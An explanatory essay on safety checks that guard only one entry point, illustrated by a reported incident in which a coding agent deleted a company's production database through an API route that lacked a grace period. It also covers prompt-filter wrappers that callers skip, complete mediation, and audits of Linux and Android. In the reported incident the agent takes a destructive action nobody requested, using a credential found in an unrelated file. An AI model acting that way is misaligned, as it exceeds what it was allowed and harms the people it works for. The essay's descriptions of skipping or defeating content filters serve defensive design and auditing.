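# Safety checks that only run if callers use the correct entry point

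## How a safety check can exist and never run

A safety check is code, or a step in a procedure, that can stop a request before it triggers an action that could do harm. Examples include a filter that screens a prompt before a language model answers it and a box that asks a person to confirm a deletion. Many checks run only when the request comes through one particular function, app or web page. If a program reaches the same action another way, the check doesn't run, the action goes ahead, and often nobody notices. This problem occurs in all kinds of software, including the checks that developers put around AI models. It also affects coding agents (AI systems that write and edit code, run commands and call services to complete a task) because they tend to work through programming interfaces, which may lack the checks that protect a person using a website.

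On 24 April 2026, the date given in the AI Incident Database, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software car-rental firms use to manage reservations. The database was on a storage volume hosted by Railway, a cloud hosting company, and the agent deleted the volume with a single request to Railway's API (application programming interface, which lets programs send commands to a service). Railway already gave customers 48 hours to undo a volume deletion made from its dashboard, the website where they manage their projects, but that safeguard didn't run for the API call.

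### The PocketOS deletion

Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, was understandably furious when he gave the customer's side the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. Mahmoud Abdelwahab gave Railway's version three days later in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The two accounts agree on what the agent sent. Abdelwahab is the better source on what happened inside Railway's systems, which Crane could not see, though Railway had a reputation to protect.

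The agent was Cursor, a code editor with a built-in coding agent, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was working on a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a copy of the system where developers try out changes. When it hit a credential mismatch, it set out to fix it by deleting a volume, although no one had told it to delete anything. It needed an API token, a string that works as a password for programs, to do this. It found one in a file on disk that Crane describes as unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains.

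The token could do far more than that. It had account-wide scope, so it had all its owner's powers in every workspace the owner belonged to. Crane wrote that nothing warned him of this when he made the token, that Railway offered no way to limit a token by operation, environment or resource, and that every token was "effectively root", meaning all-powerful. He was wrong about environments. Railway's *Public API Reference*, in a copy from January 2026, already described project tokens, which work in only one environment of one project. Abdelwahab also says the right scope existed, but concedes much of Crane's complaint. The steps for creating a token did not make the choice obvious, and the easiest option gave the broadest access.

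Crane has the stronger case on limits by operation, at least for the tokens that customers create for their own scripts. As late as August 2026, in the forum thread *Recommended way to work with Railway through AI Agents*, a customer called dimau wanted a read-only token for an AI agent, and another user replied that Railway had none. A project token for staging could not have touched the production volume. But Crane wanted the token for domain work, and if those domains pointed at the live service, he would presumably have needed a project token for production, which might well have allowed the deletion too.

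The agent used the token to send one command, which contained `volumeDelete` and the volume's identifier. `volumeDelete` is a "mutation", the term in the query language GraphQL for a request that changes data. Railway's servers authenticated the token, checked that its owner was allowed to delete the volume, and deleted it. By Crane's account, the whole thing took nine seconds. Abdelwahab describes this process as the API's ordinary contract, in which a program authenticates and calls a mutation, and the mutation runs. Deployment scripts rely on that, and the API handled the agent's request the same way it would handle a script's.

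In a statement to ABC News, quoted in Leib (2026), *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*, Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, explained that there was no 48-hour delay because the agent called "a legacy endpoint which didn't have our 'Delayed delete' logic". An endpoint is an address or named call at which a service accepts requests. "Legacy" seems too kind a description, because Railway's public instructions for developers, *Manage Volumes with the Public API*, listed deleting a volume among the everyday examples, with a warning that the call would "permanently delete the volume and all its data". The dashboard and the agent also used the same system, since Railway's *Public API* describes the public interface as the one that powers the dashboard. When a customer, sungkhum, asked about the incident in *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, someone answering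 for Railway explained that dashboard deletions went through a path with a grace period, while the agent had called a mutation without one.

Railway's staff also knew beforehand that the dashboard and the API handled deletion differently. Eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, another customer, antjanlaban, had found two volumes mounted at the same place, used `volumeDelete` to remove one, and picked the one with the production data (*Postgress volume lost*, 2026). When the customer asked for any backup, a Railway employee replied that the 48-hour window applied only to the dashboard and that the API "bypasses this safeguard and deletes immediately". The customer had made an ordinary mistake that Railway had not protected the API against, and nothing in the thread suggests an AI agent was involved.

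The other major difference between the accounts concerns the backups. Crane reported that they were deleted with the volume, because Railway stored them in it, and that the newest copy he could restore was three months old. He restored that copy, but when customers came to collect rental cars that Saturday, the rental firms had no record of them. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. According to Abdelwahab, the data had survived. Railway keeps off-site "disaster backups" for every customer, in addition to any the customer schedules, and the agent's call had set off a cascading delete (one that removes a record and everything attached to it), which made the backups look unavailable on screen.

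Crane correctly understood Railway's *Backups*, which states that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. Elsewhere in its documentation, Railway adds that backups do not protect against "deleting the volume itself". A customer who followed the documentation would therefore have concluded, as Crane did, that the data was gone. Abdelwahab does not specify which copy the team restored from.

Cooper told ABC News that his team restored the data 30 minutes after connecting with Crane, and Crane confirmed the timing in an interview. Before that, Crane had written in his post that more than 30 hours had passed without a yes or no on whether recovery was possible. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) gives 27 April as the date of Crane's message that the data had been restored, while Leib gives Sunday the 26th. Either way, PocketOS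 ran on old data for about two days.

Railway then changed the interface. As Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026) announced on 1 May, deletions through the API now wait 48 hours, like deletions in the dashboard. Abdelwahab adds that Railway also delays deleting the backups. The delay now applies to `volumeDelete` itself, so it no longer matters whether a person, a script or an agent makes the call. (Cooper also pointed to a product named Guardrails, which lets administrators switch off certain actions for other members of a team. The two policies live at the time restricted public web domains and public network proxies, and neither had anything to do with deletion.)

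The change has a small drawback. In August 2026 a customer, meirelon, complained in *Detached volumes can't be deleted* that the command line and the API both reported success while the volume stayed in the list. The customer had tried five times to delete a volume that was already in its 48-hour grace period. Some scripts create and destroy volumes all day and don't need a grace period, which may be why an API without one looked reasonable at first. Still, a confused customer with a leftover volume costing two cents a month is a much better outcome than what happened to Crane that Saturday.

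### The same gap in a few lines of code

The structure is simpler without the cloud provider. Suppose a company wants to keep forbidden prompts away from a language model. One developer writes a wrapper, a function that calls another function and adds something to it. This wrapper screens the prompt and then calls the model. The developer tests it and uses it for the company's chat page. Months later, a second developer builds a tool that summarises whatever text a user pastes in.

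```
# safe_model.py: the wrapper
def generate(prompt):
    if screen(prompt) == "forbidden":
        log("blocked")
        return REFUSAL
    log("allowed")
    return client.complete(prompt)

# test_safe_model.py: the tests
assert generate(FORBIDDEN_EXAMPLE) == REFUSAL
assert generate(ORDINARY_EXAMPLE) != REFUSAL

# chat_page.py: first developer
from safe_model import generate
reply = generate(user_text)

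# summary_tool.py: second developer
from model_client import client
reply = client.complete("Summarise: " + user_text)
```

The second developer has imported the model client directly, perhaps because the wrapper's file was hard to find or the client's manual showed `client.complete` on its first page. The summary tool works, but if a user pastes a forbidden request into it, the request reaches the model without being screened.

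The tests are not badly written, and they all pass. They call `generate`, which does what its author intended, and together they execute every line of `safe_model.py`, so a coverage tool would report 100% for that file. The problem is a missing import in `summary_tool.py`, where no existing line is faulty. Adding more tests of `generate` would not help, because a test of the wrapper cannot detect a missing import in another developer's file.

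Crane's post quotes Cooper's first reaction to the deletion as "That 1000% shouldn't be possible", followed by the remark that Railway had evals for this. Evals are tests of how an AI system behaves. Abdelwahab describes a set of them for the Railway Agent, the company's own assistant, which holds destructive operations back until the user has reviewed them. If Cooper meant those evals, they may all have passed that Friday, because they tested Railway's agent on its own route and the deletion came from another agent using a different route.

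### Five terms

The two cases share a set of parts, and it helps to have fixed names for them.

| Term | Meaning | At Railway | In the code above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protected operation | The action that a check exists to guard | Deleting a volume | Sending a prompt to the model |
| Caller | The code, person or AI agent that requests the protected operation | A customer at the dashboard; the Cursor agent | `chat_page.py`; `summary_tool.py` |
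| Entry point | Any function, endpoint, app or command through which a caller can reach the protected operation | The dashboard's delete button; the `volumeDelete` call | `generate`; `client.complete` |
| Enforcement point | The place in a system where the check runs | The dashboard's deletion path; since the fix, `volumeDelete` too | Inside `generate` |
| Coverage | The share of entry points, or of requests, on which the check runs | Before the fix, the dashboard but not `volumeDelete` | One entry point of two |

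A grace period is a slightly unusual check because it doesn't inspect or refuse anything. But like the prompt filter, it is protective code that runs on one route to an operation and is absent from another.

Entry points can be harder to count than the table suggests. In *API token cannot perform serviceDelete mutation despite personal token with broad capability*, a different Railway customer, brezzy1337, could not understand why the API kept refusing to delete a service. An employee explained that the refusal came from a scope check on OAuth tokens, which a user grants to an outside app with a list of permissions, and that personal tokens "bypass that check entirely". So two callers with different credentials can send the same mutation to the same address, and the scope check runs for only one of them. Railway plainly intends this, since a personal token is supposed to carry all its owner's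 powers. But anyone counting entry points by address would find only one and conclude that the scope check covered it.

Coverage also depends on whether one counts entry points or requests. Suppose the company's two features send the model 10,000 requests a day, 9,000 from the chat page, which is filtered, and 1,000 from the summary tool, which is not. Coverage is 50% by entry points and 90% by requests. If *c* is the share of forbidden requests that arrive on the guarded route, and *r* is the share of those that the filter catches, the company stops *c* × *r* of all forbidden requests. If forbidden requests are spread evenly over the traffic, *c* is 0.9, and with a filter that catches 99%, the company stops 0.9 × 0.99, or about 89%, of forbidden requests. A perfect filter would raise that to 90%, while sending the summary tool's requests through the existing filter would raise it to 99%.

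Assuming an even spread is optimistic, though it may be about right for accidents. A user who wants forbidden answers and discovers that the summary tool gives them will send every request there, so *c* is zero for that user and the quality of the filter makes no difference. Protecting against such a user requires full coverage, which security engineers call complete mediation.

### Skipped, defeated, or following the wrong rule

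Skipping a check means reaching the protected operation by a route that doesn't run the check, whether on purpose or not. This differs from defeating a check, which means getting it to give the wrong answer when it does run. If a user of the chat page writes a forbidden request in a cipher and `screen` lets it through, the user has defeated the filter. A user who pastes the same request in plain English into the summary tool has skipped it.

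A check that runs and can't be tricked can also let harm through if its rule is wrong. If the company's list of forbidden subjects includes explosives but not poisons, `screen` will pass a question about poisons.

One way to tell these failures apart is to imagine replacing the existing check, in the same place, with a perfect one that nobody can fool and whose rule is exactly right. If the harm would still get through, the caller skipped the check. A perfect `screen` would stop the cipher and the question about poisons, but it wouldn't help with the summary tool, which skips it.

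The PocketOS deletion involved two failures, which is part of why Crane and Railway could both describe it accurately and still seem to disagree. The permission check ran and correctly found that the token's owner could delete the volume, but it applied a bad rule that gave a token made for domain work power over production data. The grace period never ran. These faults need different repairs, and either repair might have spared PocketOS the disruption that weekend. A token that could manage only domains would have made the request fail, and a grace period on the API would have made the deletion reversible. Railway fixed the grace period within days, and Abdelwahab promised to look again at how customers choose a token's scope.

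Crane's first demand was that destructive operations require a confirmation that an agent cannot complete by itself. He suggested typing the volume's name, or approval by text message or email. The typed name looks weak by that standard, because an agent that can find a volume's identifier can presumably find and enter its name too. The check would then run on every request but record consent that no person had given. Approval on somebody's phone is harder to fake, but if Railway had required it only in the dashboard, the agent would have skipped it just as it skipped the 48-hour delay.

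A few cases are hard to classify, such as a time-out. Suppose `screen` takes too long and a version of `generate` stops waiting and sends the prompt on without a result. It seems better to count this as a fault in the check than as a skip, because the request did go through the wrapper, and the wrapper can log the time-out.

### Why a skipped check leaves no trace in its own logs

In the code above, both `log` lines are inside `generate`. When the summary tool calls `client.complete`, `generate` doesn't run, so the wrapper logs neither "blocked" nor "allowed". If a prompt goes through the filter and fools it, the wrapper logs "allowed" when it should have logged "blocked", and a reviewer who samples the log may notice the mistake. The reviewer can't find a skipped check this way because it leaves no log entry.

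The skipped check doesn't show up in the usual statistics either. Suppose the filter blocks 90 of the 9,000 prompts it checks in a day. The team's monitoring page shows a block rate of 1%, and would show the same rate whether the summary tool sent a thousand prompts that day or a million, because both counts include only prompts from the guarded route. When a new unguarded route opens, the monitoring page won't change unless users switch to that route from the chat page.

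Railway's safeguard had the same problem. When a customer deleted a volume in the dashboard, Railway queued the deletion and emailed the customer a link to restore the volume. In effect, that email recorded that the safeguard had run. The employee's description of the API before the fix includes no queue, so there would have been no pending deletion to email the customer about. Since the fix, API deletions also trigger the email. meirelon received one, although the API itself still returned only "true", without mentioning the 48 hours.

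Evidence of a skipped check therefore has to come from somewhere other than the check, most naturally from the protected operation. The company in the example pays for each call to the model. If the bill shows 10,000 calls and the wrapper's log shows 8,910 prompts allowed through, the difference is 1,090 calls. The summary tool accounts for 1,000 of these, and the other 90 might be automatic retries, which the client makes after a network error and which the bill counts separately. This comparison is rough, so it will expose a whole feature that never calls the wrapper but may well miss a script that runs twice a week. It also requires someone to have both numbers, and in many companies one team looks after the filter while another pays the bill.

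If nothing else reveals a skipped check, people learn of it from the damage. PocketOS found out quickly because its production database was missing. When a prompt skips a content filter, the page still works and the answer looks normal, so the user has no reason to complain. Public incident reports will therefore lean heavily towards deletions and outages, which makes them a poor guide to how often callers skip checks whose absence is harder to notice.

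## Complete mediation, or why every route must pass the check

The US Air Force met this problem in the early 1970s, when it wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. A user without a Top Secret clearance could write and run programs on a machine that held Top Secret files, and the operating system had to stop those programs from reading the files by any route. A panel of specialists studied the problem for seven months, and *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) sets out the panel's recommendations.

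The panel built its plan around the reference monitor, the idea that a system checks every attempt by a program to use a file, a device or another program against a list of what that program's user may do. Anderson gives three requirements for the hardware and software that make this check. They must be tamper-proof, they "must always be invoked", and they must be small enough to analyse and test completely.

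Anderson allows an exception to "always" for trustworthy programs, but the exempt programs become part of the security apparatus, so they too must be tamper-proof and small enough to verify. The company with the chat page has made its summary tool part of its content filter by letting the tool call the model directly. Someone would then have to verify that the tool never passes on a forbidden prompt, which is hopeless because it passes on whatever users paste in.

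Anderson's example was a Honeywell computer, the HIS 635, running the GCOS III operating system. The hardware kept each user's program inside its own area of memory. But programs had to call GCOS III for input and output, and most of GCOS III ran with the memory check switched off, so the check wasn't always invoked. Even if GCOS III itself counted as the checking mechanism, it was far too big for anyone to verify in full, at 200,000 to 300,000 instructions including its supporting software. Several teams of testers had already broken into it.

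Three years later Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, listed complete mediation among eight principles for designing protection mechanisms: "Every access to every object must be checked for authority." They meant this to cover startup, shutdown, recovery and maintenance as well as normal operation. This is demanding, because even a script that an engineer runs to restore a backup is an entry point that needs the check. They added that the system needs a foolproof way to identify who is making each request, and that if it saves time by remembering the result of an earlier check, it must update that result whenever someone's permissions change.

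Saltzer and Schroeder picture protection as a wall around each object, with a door in the wall and a guard at the door. The wrapper on the company's model was a guard, but there was no wall to stop callers from going around it. As an example of a wall, they describe a computer with extra hardware on the path between the processor and the memory. This hardware compares every address a program uses with two numbers in a register, which mark out the memory the program may access. A program that could change those numbers could read anything, so only a program running in a privileged state may load the register. Programs must also be kept from simply putting themselves in that state, so the one instruction that switches it on also transfers control to a planned location in the supervisor, the core program of the operating system. A user's program therefore can't gain the privilege and keep running.

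Mistakes that open unwanted access paths "will not be noticed during normal use", so Saltzer and Schroeder recommended inspecting the software line by line. The need for this inspection is another reason to keep the mechanism small.

Another of Saltzer and Schroeder's principles, "least common mechanism", can conflict with complete mediation. It advises designers to share as little machinery as possible between users, since a mistake in shared machinery can hurt everybody. Saltzer and Schroeder prefer offering a function as a library procedure to building it into the supervisor, because users who distrust the procedure can replace it or leave it out. This is good advice for most functions but not for a safety check, which no longer protects anything if callers can leave it out. They describe the principles as warnings rather than absolute rules, so a designer can reasonably share the check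 and little else.

Anderson's three requirements still appear almost word for word in NIST SP 800-53, the US government's catalogue of security controls. But CSF Tools' *AC-25* shows that the reference monitor control is in none of the catalogue's baselines, which are the standard sets of controls for low-, moderate- and high-impact systems. An agency can therefore meet even the high baseline without building a reference monitor.

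### The requirement as a property of a graph

A program can test for complete mediation using a call graph, which has a dot for every function and an arrow from each function to every function it calls. The program marks the entry points, the protected operation and the functions that run the check. It then deletes the checking functions and their arrows. Mediation is complete if no path remains from any entry point to the operation.

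In symbols, let *G* be the graph, *S* the set of entry points, *t* the protected operation and *C* the set of functions that run the check. Mediation is complete when *G* − *C* contains no path from any member of *S* to *t*. If *C* has only one member, graph theorists say that it dominates *t*. The company with two features fails the test:

```
Before:   chat_page     ->  generate (filter)  ->  client.complete
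          summary_tool  ------------------------>  client.complete

After deleting generate:
          chat_page
          summary_tool  ------------------------>  client.complete
```

Before the fix, Railway's `volumeDelete` would have failed it too.

You can repair a graph that fails by adding the check to the remaining paths or by removing those paths. Anderson thought that even a Honeywell machine of that generation could safely run a query system, which lets people look things up in a database, if the system checked every reference to the data and users could do nothing else on the machine. Once users could write their own programs, there were too many routes.

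Searching a graph for a path is quick, even when the graph is large. It is much harder to draw the graph correctly. Programs sometimes work out the name of a function only as they run, or send a message to another program that does the work. An administrator may also open the database with a tool that appears nowhere in the source code. A missing arrow can be exactly the route that skips the check. So the two possible results of the search deserve different amounts of trust. A path that can really run proves there is a gap, while finding no path proves mediation only if the graph is complete. Anderson made a similar point about "tiger teams", the experts whom organisations asked to break into their own systems. If a team failed, its employer would learn only that the state of the system's security was unknown. (None of the known teams had failed.)

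A call graph also doesn't show the control flow within a function. A function may contain the check but have a branch that skips it, or it may run the check after the operation. The test must therefore be repeated inside each function that contains both the check and the operation, following branches instead of calls.

### Forty chances to forget

Suppose 40 places in a program perform a protected operation, and the developer who writes each one has to add the check. If developers forget it 2% of the time (a figure chosen only for illustration) and the omissions are independent, the chance of at least one gap is 1 − 0.98^40, or about 55%. If the check is instead part of the operation, one developer writes it once, and the chance of a gap is 2%. To match that with 40 separate checks, developers could forget only about one time in 2,000.

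A shared wrapper alone doesn't reduce the chance of a gap to 2%. If 40 developers each had to remember to call `generate` instead of `client.complete`, the chance would return to 55% or slightly more.

The independence assumption is doubtful because developers copy code from each other, and a copy of a function that lacks the check lacks it too. Suppose the 40 places come from eight originals, each of which ends up in five places. There are then eight chances to forget the check instead of 40, and the probability of at least one gap falls to 1 − 0.98^8, about 15%. The expected number of gaps stays at 40 × 0.02 = 0.8, because expected values add whether or not the events are independent.

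| Origin of the 40 places | Chance of any gap | Expected gaps | Average number of gaps when there are any |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 originals | 55% | 0.8 | 1.4 |
| 8 originals, 5 places each | 15% | 0.8 | 5.4 |
| 1 original, 40 places | 2% | 0.8 | 40 |

So 55% is not a safe estimate for real software. With a 2% omission rate, the chance of any gap could be from 2%, if all the omissions happen together, to 80%, if no two do. Copying code between callers makes gaps less likely, but when one occurs, more callers skip the check.

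The last row also describes a single shared check. If its author forgets it, all 40 routes are open, so sharing the check doesn't reduce the expected number of unguarded routes. For accidents spread evenly over the routes, 2% of requests go unguarded on average in every row. The shared check helps much more against an attacker who needs only one gap, because it lowers the chance of one from 55% to 2%. It is also easier to test and repair. If the shared check is missing, a forbidden request on any route will reveal the problem, whereas finding one bad route among 40 could take 40 tests. Fixing the shared check also fixes every route at once, so the developer doesn't have to look for the same mistake in 39 other copies.

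### A check on the path that still fails

Operating systems seem to offer an ideal place for a single check. The core of the system, called the kernel, controls the files and network connections, and an ordinary program can use them only by sending the kernel a request, called a system call. Developers of security software have therefore written system call wrappers, which inspect each call before the kernel carries it out. Every system call goes through the wrapper, so deleting the wrapper from the graph leaves no path from the program to the files and connections.

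Watson's *Exploiting Concurrency Vulnerabilities in System Call Wrappers* (2007) showed that sending every system call through a wrapper that checks it isn't enough. Some of a request's data, such as a file name, stays in the program's own memory. The wrapper copies the name and approves it, and a moment later the kernel makes its own copy. If the program changes the name between the two copies, the kernel acts on a name that the wrapper never checked. Security researchers call this a time-of-check-to-time-of-use flaw.

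Watson got past all three wrapper systems he attacked. In one, the Generic Software Wrappers Toolkit, he judged that 16 of the 23 wrappers he considered had at least one flaw of this general kind. The sound ones included one that only counted system calls and one that relied on the kernel's own record of a program's privileges. Neither used information that the program could change in the interval. Watson draws the wrapper and the reference monitor side by side and calls the resemblance misleading.

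This case falls somewhere between skipping a check and defeating it. The wrapper ran and logged the request as approved. But even a perfect check at the same point would have approved the request, because the name was harmless when the wrapper copied it. The graph test must therefore also require that the thing checked is the thing used, and that nobody can change it in between.

### Auditing the hooks in the Linux kernel

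Linux Security Modules (LSM) is a framework that lets administrators add their own access rules to the Linux kernel. To deal with the interval between check and use, its developers placed hooks, short calls to whichever security module the administrator has chosen, inside the kernel's own functions, just before the operations they guard. As *Runtime Verification of Authorization Hook Placement for the Linux Security Modules Framework* (Edwards, Jaeger and Zhang, 2002) explains, a hook beside the operation checks the object that the kernel is about to use, but there is no longer one obvious place that every request must pass, because any kernel function may touch sensitive data. The developers could forget a hook because they placed them by hand.

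The same three researchers, then at IBM, looked for missing hooks in two ways. The first, described in *Using CQUAL for Static Analysis of Authorization Hook Placement* (Zhang, Edwards and Jaeger, 2002), is close to the graph test. CQUAL lets programmers label variables in a C program and reports an error when the labels conflict. Zhang and colleagues picked out the kernel's sensitive data types, such as files, sockets and shared memory. They labeled every newly declared variable of these types "unchecked" and required the label "checked" wherever a function used one of its inputs in a sensitive operation. Only a hook could change "unchecked" to "checked", so CQUAL reported a conflict if an object could reach a sensitive operation without passing through a hook.

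The kernel was too big to label by hand, so a modified compiler found the right places and scripts inserted the labels. The method also required verifying that no function checked one object and then put another in the same variable, a problem related to Watson's but less serious. It left out global variables, which accounted for less than 2% of the sensitive objects.

Zhang and colleagues found some potential vulnerabilities and showed that one was exploitable. They sent the finding and a patch to the LSM mailing list, and later kernels included the fix. The people who wrote the hooks were working on a framework whose whole purpose was access control, and Zhang and colleagues described them as "highly-skilled kernel programmers".

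A path can contain a hook and still be wrong if the hook checks permission to read a file and the kernel then writes to it. Zhang and colleagues distinguish complete mediation, where some check comes before every operation, from complete authorisation, where the right check does. Working out the right check was difficult because nobody had written a full list of what each operation requires.

Edwards and colleagues managed without the list. They assumed that most hooks were in the right place and looked for exceptions. They altered version 2.4.16 of the kernel, with the LSM hooks added, to record system calls, hooks and sensitive operations as it ran, and then compared the records. One of their rules was that the same operation, in the same system call with the same inputs, must go through the same checks whichever path the kernel takes. They treated a path with fewer checks as a likely mistake.

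This revealed three misplaced hooks in the file system, which the developers have since fixed, and a fourth anomaly that led to much discussion. Some differences need human judgement. For instance, when a program reads a file, the kernel checks permission to read it, but also looks at the directory containing the file to decide whether to send a signal about the read. The tools flagged the directory access because no check covered it, and a person had to decide whether one should.

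The number of gaps found is small, but these methods miss some. Recording a running kernel reveals only the routes the test programs take. Analysing the source code covers many more routes, but it produces more false alarms and can't easily determine which permission an operation needs. Edwards and colleagues considered the two methods complementary, but did not regard either as proof that every hook was in place.

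### Android services with several entry points

Android, Google's operating system for phones, has many more routes to audit. Apps reach the telephone, the Wi-Fi settings and other shared resources through system services, which are separate programs that accept their requests. Android 4.4 had 70 such services written in Java, with 1,010 methods that apps could call. Even if each method had only a one-in-a-thousand chance of missing its check, independently of the others, there would be a 64% chance of at least one gap.

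*Kratos* (Shao, Ott and colleagues, 2016) presents a tool of the same name that looks for gaps by comparing entry points. The tool builds a call graph of Android's services and labels each function with the checks it performs, such as whether the app holds a certain permission or is running in the foreground. It reports an inconsistency when two entry points reach the same inner function through different checks. Like Edwards and colleagues, Shao and colleagues didn't need to know in advance what Android ought to protect.

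In Android, one method for changing Wi-Fi settings required three permissions, including one reserved for Android's own software, so ordinary apps could not use it. Another method gave an app a channel to the same inner component but required only the other two permissions. Android also had three routes for ending a phone call. One service required a system permission, and another required a permission that ordinary apps can obtain. The third route, a component that listened for a certain message, had no check, so an app with no permissions could hang up on a user's call.

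Shao and colleagues ran the tool on four versions of Android from Google and two customised by phone makers and carriers, then checked every report by hand.

| System | Methods apps could call | Inconsistencies reported | Confirmed | Exploitable by an ordinary app |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Android 4.4 | 1,010 | 21 | 16 | 8 |
| Android 5.0 | 1,483 | 61 | 50 | 11 |
| Android 5.1 | 1,510 | 63 | 49 | 10 |
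| Android M preview | 1,490 | 73 | 58 | 8 |
| AT&T HTC One (4.4.2) | 1,868 | 29 | 20 | 8 |
| T-Mobile Samsung Galaxy Note 3 (4.4.2) | 2,463 | 128 | 102 | 10 |

More than four in five of the confirmed inconsistencies were not exploitable, often because both routes required a permission that ordinary apps can't get. Many of the exploitable ones appeared in more than one system, and Shao and colleagues count 14 distinct vulnerabilities. Google's security team had replied about 11, confirming each and rating it low in severity.

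Between Android 4.4 and 5.0, the number of services rose from 70 to 89, while confirmed inconsistencies rose from 16 to 50. Shao and colleagues noticed that many of the new services did much the same work as old ones. A developer who writes a second service for an existing function has to know which checks the first one makes, and Google's source code suggests that developers didn't always know. Someone had written "Do we need a permissions check here?" beside two methods that report whether a phone has a screen lock. In another comment, a developer warned that only the device administration manager may call a method that sets how long the screen stays on, but the method had no check to enforce this.

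The screen method also shows the main weakness of looking for inconsistencies. Samsung's own version of the method for the Galaxy Note 3 included a check, so the tool could report a difference. If Samsung had left the check out too, the two routes would have agreed and the tool would have reported nothing. The tool also has nothing to compare when a resource has only one route. The counts in the table are therefore better read as minimums, and Shao and colleagues acknowledge that they had no way to measure what the tool missed.

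Comparing routes inside the services also leaves out the file system underneath. The file permissions Android inherits from Unix stop an app from opening certain files, but a system service has more privileges and may open such a file for the app. The permission check then runs and correctly approves the service, even though the app benefits. Gorski (2020), in *Semi-Automated Evaluation of Access Control Enforcement in the Android Platform*, built a tool to look for services that improperly pass on access to sensitive files, and found 12 vulnerable methods in Android 9.

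### Checks inside the caller's own process

Other studies found the skippable-wrapper problem in Android itself. App developers usually contact a system service by calling a service helper, Android code that prepares and sends the message. Some helpers also performed checks, and the service didn't always repeat them. But a helper runs inside the app's own process, where the app's code can reach everything the helper can, so an app could contact the service directly and skip the helper's checks. Gu, Cheng and colleagues (2017), in *Exploiting android system services through bypassing service helpers*, used such gaps to read data from a phone's NFC chip (used for contactless payments) in the background and to crash the whole system.

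He, Gu and colleagues (2022) followed this up across seven versions of Android in *A Systematic Study of Android Non-SDK (Hidden) Service API Security*. Their tool, ServiceAudit, pairs each helper method with the service method that receives its message and collects the checks on both sides. If the helper checks a value that the app passes in and the service does not, the tool looks for a vulnerability.

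In one of the gaps, a helper checked whether an app was allowed to read the user's wallpaper, but the service itself gave the picture to any app that requested it. Other helpers limited how many requests an app could make, so an app that bypassed them could exhaust the phone's resources. The fingerprint service did run a check, but it relied on the helper to identify the calling app, so an app that skipped the helper could give a false name. Saltzer and Schroeder foresaw this problem when they asked for a foolproof way to identify the source of every request. Android has one, because the system that carries messages between processes records who sent them, but the fingerprint service didn't use it to identify the caller.

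In Android 6 the tool flagged 133 of 1,826 service methods. He and colleagues checked all 133 by hand, confirmed 112 and exploited 32. The group's previous tool had flagged 143, of which only 32 were real. The number flagged then fell with every version they examined, to 109, 85, 68, 31, 27 and finally 25 in Android 12, while the number of service methods grew to 3,210. The share of methods flagged fell from about 7% to under 1%. He and colleagues did not confirm all the later cases by hand, so those figures include an unknown number of false alarms. They found only one serious problem in Android 11 and none in Android 12.

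Google had tried two remedies. From Android 9 onwards, it blocked apps from calling many of the hidden methods that bypass the helpers. Like the helpers, the block ran inside the app's process, so it failed Anderson's requirement that the mechanism be tamper-proof, and developers found a way around it with each new release. A service could not make up for this by refusing messages from an app's own code, because they are indistinguishable to the service from messages sent by Android's code in the same process. Google also added the missing checks to the services, which run in processes that apps don't control. He and colleagues credit these checks with closing almost all the gaps.

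Moving a check into the service can be hard. For instance, a helper can see directly whether the app's window is active, but a service can't. He et al. would prefer that Android's build tools automatically add a standard check to every service method that receives messages. Google has instead added checks by hand in many places, so developers can still forget one when they write a new service method.

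## What a caller must do to skip a check, from documentation to architecture

A check is enforced by convention if it runs only when callers follow a practice, such as using a wrapper or obeying a document. It is enforced by architecture if callers have no way to reach the protected operation without it. Many checks fall somewhere in between. For example, developers could get past Google's block on Android's hidden methods, but only with a new trick for each release.

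Rusty Russell (2008), a Linux kernel programmer, published a scale that scores programming interfaces from 1 to 10 by how hard they are to misuse. An interface gets 3 if people must read the documentation to use it correctly, 7 if the obvious use is probably correct, and 9 if the compiler rejects mistakes. A 10 goes to an imaginary function that always does what the programmer meant, though Russell notes that even this "can be abused by not calling it at all". His scale therefore covers only callers who have already found the right function. The summary tool would still skip the company's `generate` even if it scored 10.

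The scale below starts earlier and orders checks by what a caller must do to skip them.

| What the caller must do | Example | Who decides whether the check runs | Evidence of a skip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave a document unread | A wiki page asks developers to screen prompts | Each developer | None |
| Import a different function | `client.complete` instead of `generate` | Each developer | A line in the caller's source code |
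| Ignore a warning | The unscreened function prints a message | Each developer, after a reminder | The message, if anyone keeps the output |
| Set an off switch | A filter accepts the setting "none" | Whoever controls the caller's code or settings | The setting, if a reviewer can see it |
| Break the language's access rules | Code reaches into a private part of another class | The author of the class, and sometimes whoever starts the program | Unusual code, and sometimes a start-up option |
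| Obtain a withheld credential | Only an administrator's password lifts the check | The administrator | The server's records, if it keeps them |

A caller can leave a document unread or import the wrong function without learning that a check exists. A good name helps a little. Russell's example is `exit` and `_exit`, two Unix functions that end a program. `_exit` skips clean-up work the program has registered, and the underscore is a hint that most people want `exit`. If the company had renamed `client.complete` to `complete_unscreened`, the second developer might have questioned it, and a reviewer could have searched the code for "unscreened".

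When a check has several ways around it, its place on the scale is that of the easiest one.

### Git's commit hooks

Developers use a program called Git to record changes to source code. Each recorded set of changes is called a commit, and developers share commits by pushing them to a server. Before recording a commit, Git can run a script called a pre-commit hook, which might test the code or search it for passwords. If the script reports a failure, Git cancels the commit.

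Git's own guide, *Customizing Git*, explains that a developer can bypass a pre-commit hook by typing `git commit --no-verify`. It also warns that Git doesn't copy these hooks when someone clones a repository (makes their own copy of a project). A new team member therefore has no hook until they install it, which usually means finding and following instructions. Because they can skip the check by doing nothing, the hook belongs at the bottom of the scale, with unread documentation.

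A caller can also skip the pre-commit hook by removing the hook file's execute permission or by changing a setting to point Git to a different folder of hooks, according to Debian's *githooks.adoc*, a copy of Git's manual page. The command `git am`, which turns emailed patches into commits, runs the pre-commit script only if one of the command's own hooks calls it.

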